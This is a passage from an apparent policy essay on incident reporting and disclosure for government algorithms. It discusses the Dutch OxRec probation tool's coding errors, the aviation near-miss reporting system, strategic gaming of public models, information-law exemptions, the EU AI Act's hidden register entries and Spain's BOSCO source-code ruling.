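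British departments have to describe their algorithmic tools in public records. Data protection law also requires them to report security breaches, but a miscalculation doesn't normally count as one. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective their systems are, but not to report individual failures.

An agency that wants to report voluntarily can start from a form by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

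Only seven of the form's 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name, its version and the date of the first known occurrence are optional. This is sensible for a form that anyone can submit, since a claimant or journalist seldom knows the version. But an agency reporting its own failure should know the name and version, and without them nobody can match the incident to an entry in the change log. The form also has no field for the date when someone detected the fault. Perset and colleagues expect some users to make more fields mandatory, and governments should do so for their own systems.

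The form's most useful feature for governments is that it covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. An agency can report a faulty risk score as a hazard without first proving that the score changed someone's sentence.

A common form would also make reports easier to compare when a fault in one supplier's model affects agencies in several countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed some in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

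### The errors in the Dutch probation tool

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors, courts and the prison service on suspects and offenders. In 2018 it began using OxRec, a model developed at Oxford University that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years from facts such as age, sex and drug use. For reoffending of any kind, a chance between 30 and 50 percent counts as medium risk and anything higher as high risk.

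In 2025 the Dutch Justice Inspectorate carried out its first investigation of algorithms and compared the probation service's software with the published model. It found three coding errors (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*). Programmers had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so the software underestimated detainees' risk of reoffending and overestimated everyone else's. They had also entered a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571, which made drug users' risk look too low.

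The third error was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This did no harm because the swap had put the "not detained" label on the formula for detainees, so these people got the right formula by accident.

The justice ministry told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the probation service corrected the swap in the autumn of 2025. The ministry mentioned "some adjustments" but named only this one. If programmers left the six-month rule unchanged, their repair would have given people in short detention the wrong formula for the first time. An incident report listing each repair and its date would show whether they also changed the rule.

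The probation service had also altered the model by leaving out two facts about each person. It left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. Instead of retraining the model without it, the service gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one. This can work for a group's average, but it is wrong for each individual. The service also left out severe mental illness. The software treated everyone as free of it, which made the risk of people with psychosis, for example, look too low.

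The inspectorate dated the coding errors using the code, the design documents and the version control system, which stores successive copies of the code. All three errors had been there since the launch in 2018. Without the old copies, the inspectorate could have found the errors but might not have known which years of advice they affected.

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate simulated combinations of answers with and without the faults. The faults always made the estimated chance of reoffending at least slightly wrong. For general reoffending, they put 14.4 percent of cases in a risk category that was too low and 6.7 percent in one that was too high, so about 21 percent were misclassified. For violent reoffending, about 6 percent were misclassified. These figures come from simulations rather than case files, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

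The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) gives a less precise figure, "approximately a quarter," which a member of parliament repeated. The ministry attributed the 21 percent to errors in implementing the software, but the inspectorate's simulation also included the effect of the omitted facts.

OxRec has also been criticized for relying on old Swedish data. Seena Fazel, one of its developers, disputed this, saying they had revised and adapted the model for the Dutch population (NL Times, 2026). They did adjust it in 2018, but according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, this lowered everyone's score in the same way and kept the Swedish weights. The criticism is therefore mostly right about the weights, but it is unrelated to the coding errors.

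### Seven years unnoticed, seven months unannounced

Outsiders had most of what they needed to find the errors, but not the probation service's own code, which contained them. OxRec's developers published its formulas and weights in a scientific journal in 2019, and the law professor Gijs van Dijck criticized the tool in 2020 for using a neighborhood score that could stand in for ethnicity. Without the code, critics could not compare 0.512 with 0.571. The probation service could have done so at any time, but the inspectorate found that it had too few software tests and did not regularly check the model's predictions.

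The inspectorate told the boards of the three organizations about its first findings in July 2025. The ministry also heard in mid-2025 and received the final report in December. The public learned of the faults on February 12, 2026, when the report came out and the probation service paused the tool. At the usual rate of about 43,500 uses a year, staff would have run OxRec roughly 25,000 more times between July and the pause, though the swap was not present for some of that period.

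In written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the state secretary for justice said that the probation service could not have paused the tool earlier. A pause would change how staff drew up their advice and affect the daily work of many employees, so the service first had to make new working arrangements. The inspectorate also understood that stopping the tool would seriously disrupt the service. That is a fair reason to prepare a pause carefully, but the probation service could have warned judges much sooner. From July, a sentence on each report explaining why the risk score might be wrong would have let judges give it less weight.

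Staff may have corrected some bad scores themselves. They could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and their final judgment matched its result in 78 percent of cases. But the probation service told them in a training podcast that their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss, and some interviewed staff gave the tool as much weight as their own view. In its internal briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the ministry acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions on pre-trial detention and sentencing.

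The people scored appear to have received no individual notice. Neither the ministry's letter nor its answers to parliament mention notifying them, although the ministry coordinated the pause with prosecutors, courts and the prison service. The probation service knows who they are because, according to the Algorithm Register, each person receives the advisory report, as do the prosecutor and judge.

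The ministry says nobody can establish afterwards whether staff would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgment. The state secretary answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). That answer offers little reassurance, since the inspectorate had not examined individual cases and the ministry considered the effect impossible to trace.

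The probation service has collected data since 2018 and could recalculate the score of anyone whose answers it still has. It could start with people who are still in detention or under supervision and whose risk category would fall. The ministry is right that a corrected score can't prove that a judge would have decided differently, but these people and their lawyers could use it to decide whether to bring a challenge. If the simulated 6.7 percent holds for real cases, about 2,900 uses a year put someone in too high a category for general reoffending.

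Article 73 would not have exposed the errors sooner, because nobody knew about them. It also might not cover OxRec. The inspectorate considers the tool a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030, but the probation service argued that it isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. The Act doesn't require an AI system to keep learning, though the line between AI and ordinary statistics is disputed. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines that line.

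### What an incident report should contain

The public documents on OxRec contain much of what an incident report needs, but readers have to assemble it from the inspectorate's findings, a letter and two sets of parliamentary answers. The table compares this information with a report the city could write about its payday error.

| Field | OxRec | The city's model |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The probation service's own software for OxRec | BEN-014, version 7 |
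| Onset | First use in 2018 | June 2 |
| Detection | Inspectorate's 2025 investigation; boards told in July | June 20, by a caseworker |
| People affected | About 43,500 uses a year; estimated 21% in the wrong category for general reoffending | 150 people flagged by mistake; payments up to 22 days late |
| Cause | Swapped formulas, a wrong weight, omitted facts and too few tests | Code counted a second payday as undeclared income; tests covered only months with one payday |
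| Repair | Swap corrected in autumn 2025; tool paused February 12, 2026 | Version 8 on June 24; copy of version 7 kept |
| Remedy | None announced for the people scored | All 150 paid and told why; late fees refunded; flags marked as mistakes |

The report should give separate dates for when the failure began and when it was detected, because the gap shows how well the agency monitors its system. The gap was 18 days for the city and about seven years for OxRec. The report's account of the cause should include why tests missed the fault. If the city recorded only the coding error, programmers would fix that line but might keep testing with months with one payday.

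The agency should report how many people were affected and how it counted them, since a simulation and a review of real cases can produce very different numbers. It should also say who benefited from the error. OxRec's scores were more often too low than too high, which may have led courts to release some people with too little supervision. The agency can't contact unknown future victims, but it can warn the courts about open cases.

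The city should report a failure before it can fill in every field. It could publish the version, the onset and a plain description within two days, then add the count and the remedy as dated updates. Early figures will sometimes be wrong, so it should keep them visible beside the corrections.

### Whether aviation's bargain suits a government

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

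The US government responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish people. It also waives some penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days and meets other conditions.

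A government programmer who discovers having swapped two formulas years ago has a reason to correct them quietly. If that programmer could report the mistake without risking a career, the agency might learn about it years before an inspector arrived, and other agencies could check their own code for the same error.

The confidentiality of aviation's near-miss reporting system doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. When a plane crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes its findings. When a benefits model wrongly withholds someone's money, the harm has already happened, so the failure is closer to a crash than to a near miss. The person harmed needs the agency's name, the model version and the dates to seek a remedy, the kinds of details that anonymous reports leave out.

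Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a personal reason to want faults fixed. Officials rarely depend on the models they run, and an agency that reports in confidence could withhold an explanation from the people it owes one. Governments should therefore offer confidentiality to employees but not to agencies. The city can leave the programmer's name out of its report and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake, but still publish everything else in the table.

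Agencies could share errors that staff catch before launch through a confidential channel like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, because nobody has lost anything. An error should count as a near miss only if no faulty output was used in a real case, which the agency can check in its case records. A looser test, such as whether the harm was significant, would tempt agencies to classify embarrassing incidents as near misses.

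Agencies can reasonably object that public reports will attract lawsuits and make staff more guarded in what they write. Investigators can make staff less guarded by interviewing them in confidence and publishing only the findings. Lawsuits are harder to avoid, because some will be justified. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and sometimes conflicting goals. Aviation's confidential reporting system exists mainly to help the industry learn, whereas a government also has to answer to the people it harmed, even when that makes its staff somewhat less candid.

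Reports from employees won't be enough if nobody inside the agency notices the fault. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) favors combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In the city's case, a claimant paid every four weeks might notice the payday error before any caseworker did. The letter about the delayed payment could explain how to report a suspected fault separately from an appeal, and staff could look for several similar reports about the same version.

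## What governments may keep secret about a change

An agency that changes a system may have good reasons to withhold some of the details. Claimants could use them to cheat, and smugglers to avoid a search. Disclosure could also reveal a supplier's trade secret or discourage staff from giving candid advice. These reasons justify more secrecy for some details than for others, and they seldom justify hiding that a change took place.

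### When people can game a model

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a model used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (2015), the paper that founded the field, treats this as a two-player game. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and people who know the rule alter the information it uses if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

Suppose the fictional city publishes its whole benefits model, including the review cut-off of 0.75. Avoiding a review is worth $60 to each claimant, and lowering a score by 0.01 costs $10 in trouble and risk. Claimants with scores from 0.75 to just under 0.81 will alter their answers to escape review. The city could respond by lowering the cut-off to 0.69. A claimant at 0.75 would then have to spend more than $60 to escape review, so the city could keep the rule public and still flag everyone it meant to flag. But honest claimants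 between 0.69 and 0.75, whom the city never meant to check, would have to alter their answers or wait for a review.

Disclosure harms accuracy when people can change an input without changing the fact it stands for. If the model flags claims filed after midnight, a claimant who knows this can file in the morning instead. The claim is as likely to contain an error as before, but the model no longer flags it. Disclosure may help if it leads people to fix the underlying problem. If the model flags claimants who haven't reported a pay rise, those who know this may report it, and the city will pay fewer people the wrong amount. The city can find out which is happening by checking a random sample of unflagged claims before and after disclosure. If errors among them become more common, people are probably gaming the model.

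Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that people try to learn and game hidden rules too. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), simulated applicants started with a set of possible rules and updated their beliefs about which was in use as they observed decisions. If the decisions eventually reveal the rule, accuracy should approach what it would have been if the decision-maker had published the rule at the start. A fraud ring that files hundreds of claims will learn much faster than an honest person who files one, so secrecy may be least effective against the people the model is meant to catch.

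*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) proposes measuring the loss from disclosure by comparing a public model's results with the best results possible if nobody behaved strategically. If the city's model would find 1,500 overpayments without any gaming and 1,350 once it is public, the loss is 10 percent. But this comparison can exaggerate the benefit of secrecy, because people may game a secret model too. If that gaming would have reduced the total to 1,400, the city finds only 50 fewer overpayments by publishing the model.

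Openness can even help the decision-maker. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves this for certain rules that involve random choices, because the two sides' interests partly coincide. For example, an honest claimant and the city both want a correct claim paid quickly.

### A cut-off, a list of inputs and a reason

A published cut-off is easy to game if people control the number it applies to. Spanish public bodies can award contracts worth less than €15,000 with almost no checks. Civio's *Se te debe una explicación*, a fundraising page by a Madrid nonprofit that investigates government, reports 3,261 contracts in one year priced between €14,900 and €14,999.99. Some of those prices may be genuine, but the pattern is hard to explain without gaming. The city's cut-off of 0.75 is different because claimants can't see their scores or easily calculate them. Someone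 who learns that the city lowered it from 0.80 knows that reviews will be more common but doesn't know how to avoid one.

Publishing a list of inputs is riskier, but the risk varies by input. Claimants can't change their age and can't easily change the earnings their employer reports to the tax office, but an answer that nobody verifies is easier to change. The city could therefore name most of its inputs and withhold a few. People in France can already ask for the weights used in their own case, so a list like this would reveal less new information there.

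The reason for a change is usually safe to publish and sometimes useful. If the city explains that it is checking more claims because people forget to report pay rises, some will remember to report them. But if it says it has noticed forged leases from one letting agent, it warns the forgers. In that case it could say it is checking housing documents more closely and disclose the forgeries after the investigation ends.

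ICE could not have justified its silence about its detention tool in 2017 by saying that people might game the tool. The tool had stopped recommending release for anyone, so nobody could have obtained that recommendation by giving false answers.

### Exemptions in US and UK information law

The US Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for information that people could exploit. An agency that feared gaming would probably rely on Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques and also guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. That exemption covers only records compiled for law enforcement, so it fits a fraud score much better than a formula for home care. Agencies used to withhold other exploitable information under an exemption for internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011).

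Even when an exemption applies, an agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Since 2016, it has also had to foresee harm from disclosure before withholding most kinds of record. The Act separately requires agencies to publish staff instructions that affect the public. This arguably covers an instruction about when caseworkers may override a flag, but it is much less clear that it covers a file of model weights. An agency generally can't rely on an unpublished instruction against someone who had no actual notice of it.

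The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) takes its exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials publish whatever they would have to release if they had written a complete record of an algorithmic tool and someone requested it. They normally describe sensitive details more broadly, for example by giving the type of data instead of naming each source. They can leave out the whole record only in rare cases, such as when they could not publicly confirm that the tool exists.

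This approach is sensible because one sensitive field doesn't stop the others from being published. The policy recommends marking a wholly withheld field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason. One of its two examples explains how the information could help people evade a defense tool, but the other says only "National security", which a reader can't assess. A bigger weakness is that officials don't have to mark a field they have only made vaguer. If a department replaces a list of data sources with "administrative data," readers can't tell whether it changed the tool, withheld a detail or wrote a careless description.

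### Police and border systems

Secrecy is easiest to justify in policing. If a border agency announces that its model now gives more weight to one route, smugglers can switch to another within days. If the people being assessed are organized, they can test a rule by sending several travelers and seeing whom officers stop.

The EU AI Act keeps some register entries entirely out of public view. Under Article 49(4) (European Commission, *Article 49*), high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities will be able to see it.

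The hidden entries also contain less than the public ones. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a public entry describes the data a system uses and its operating logic, and summarizes the user's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one was required, on data protection. Article 49(4) leaves all of this out of the hidden entries. Fear of informing criminals is a weak reason to withhold a basic description from officials who are allowed to see the entry, though a smaller file does less damage if someone steals it, and authorities can request documents in other ways.

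As a result, an agency could make a large change without having to update its entry. The remaining fields mainly cover names, contact details, purpose, status and the countries where the system is available. If a border agency added nationality as an input, the purpose and status could stay the same, and even the authorities with access to the entry would see no difference.

The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Romain Lanneau, a researcher quoted in Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, objects that police forces will assess the legality of their own experiments. Giving an independent inspector access to the full system would address much of his objection without publishing every targeting rule, but Article 49(4) itself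 only gives authorities access to the short entry.

### The BOSCO judgment

Spain's Supreme Court considered both security and intellectual property in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no without a reason, or a message that it could not complete the check.

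The number of approved beneficiaries fell from 2.4 million to close to 1.5 million after the government introduced stricter rules and made people reapply, according to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026). These changes probably explain part of the fall. But Civio heard from people who believed the BOSCO program had wrongly rejected them, and in 2019 it found significant errors in the program, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

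Civio had asked the ministry in 2018 for the specifications, test results and source code (the instructions that programmers write). Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything except the code. According to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, the council rejected the ministry's security arguments but accepted intellectual property as a reason to withhold the code. Two lower courts sided with the government. On September 11, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed them and ordered the government to give Civio the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

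The government's experts raised a serious security concern: attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The Supreme Court accepted that publishing code makes any program's flaws more dangerous. But because this is true of all software, treating it as decisive would have made all government code secret. Spanish law also requires courts to weigh the risk against the public interest in each case. The code contained no personal data. The court added that outside scrutiny can improve security, and noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

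On intellectual property, the Tribunal Supremo reasoned that copyright mainly protects an author's investment and ability to earn money. Those interests were weak here because the state had created BOSCO for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. The government could also limit the risk of copying by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or restrict its use. The court held that a general explanation of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law.

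The ruling is a weaker precedent for disclosing the code of a fraud score, because BOSCO applies eligibility rules that are already public, and reading its code would hardly help anyone cheat. The court also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority checking such programs, so a government that created one would have a better argument for secrecy. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further than the court, arguing that public algorithms should be as open as regulations because both determine decisions in advance. This argument is persuasive for eligibility rules but weaker for fraud scores, since regulations don't normally tell people which claims inspectors will check.

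The order covers BOSCO's source code but doesn't mention later versions. If the ministry edits the program, Civio may have to ask again. Although it won, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its review of the year.

### Suppliers' trade secrets

A private supplier has a better claim to secrecy than the Spanish government had. A competitor could use published weights to copy a model that a company spent years building, and good suppliers might stop bidding for public contracts.

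US law became more favorable to suppliers in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had often required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agency can therefore make information harder for the public to obtain later by promising secrecy in a contract.

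Trade secrets cover little of what the public needs to know about a change. A competitor can't rebuild a model from its version number, the date of an update or the share of students it flags. The agency can also run its own tests and publish the results. The UK exemptions policy warns that broad use of the commercial exemption would undermine the register, and tells public bodies to make their expectations clear when they invite bids.

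### Frank internal advice

An engineer who thinks version 6 is unfair to students should be able to write that to a manager without worrying that it will appear in the press. If agencies publish every draft and disagreement, staff may raise their doubts only in conversation, leaving no record for auditors.

Exemption 5 of the US act protects this kind of advice, generally for 25 years. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the exemption covers discussion before a decision but not the reasons an agency adopts for it. Facts that an agency can separate from the advice are usually not protected either. The city could keep the engineer's memo private but would have a weak case for hiding the error rate in it. In the BOSCO case, a lower court had also cited the secrecy of decision-making, but the Tribunal Supremo dismissed this because the lower court had not explained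 why it applied.

### Between full disclosure and silence

An agency with a real need for secrecy can still choose how much to publish and when.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Surprise while the rule is new; an eventual public record | The chance to object early, or to appeal if the deadline passes first |
| Public summary, full file for an auditor | Detection methods and trade secrets, with an expert check | The public's ability to check the auditor's work |
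| Fact and date only | Almost all the content | The reason, and any indication of who is affected |

Delay works best for information that soon stops being useful to cheats, such as the name of a forger under investigation. It works badly if successive versions of a system are similar, because last year's inputs then reveal most of this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. In this model, hiding the current rule can also hurt the decision-maker, multiplying the upper limit on its mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that people give more weight to older rules. With γ at 0.9, the limit becomes ten times as high. This is a worst case, and the model assumes that some rule could classify everyone correctly, so the result does not mean that a benefits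 office would make ten times as many errors. But delay could leave its claimants adapting to a rule that no longer applies.

If delaying publication hides information a claimant would need for an appeal, the agency should start the appeal period when it publishes that information. It could also publish a hash of the full log entry on the day of the change, so that it can later show the entry hasn't been altered.

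An auditor can find errors that a summary would hide, as the Dutch inspectorate did when it read the probation service's code. The auditor needs the complete log entry, access to the system and the right to publish conclusions without the agency's approval. Journalists or researchers could get similar access under the conditions suggested in the BOSCO judgment, but a confidentiality promise that stopped Civio from describing an error would defeat the purpose of that access.

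If an agency disclosed only the date of a change, outsiders with data on outcomes could still estimate its effect. Hausman used the date of ICE's 2017 edit in this way. However, few claimants have such data, so a date alone is a poor substitute for a summary. Disclosing only the date suits the rare case in which even a general description would help someone evade a search.

A city could disclose a change in stages if its AI system started checking whether several benefit claims used the same bank account. On the day of the change, the city would publish the date, the new version number, the number of extra reviews and the effect on each group of claimants. A fraud ring could not learn from this information that it should open more accounts. An auditor would receive the full record of the change at once and check whether the new test wrongly flagged families who shared an account. After a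 year, the city would disclose that the system checks for shared accounts, unless the auditor agreed that this still needed to be secret. In the meantime, if a claim was wrongly delayed, caseworkers would tell the claimant enough about the problem to correct it.
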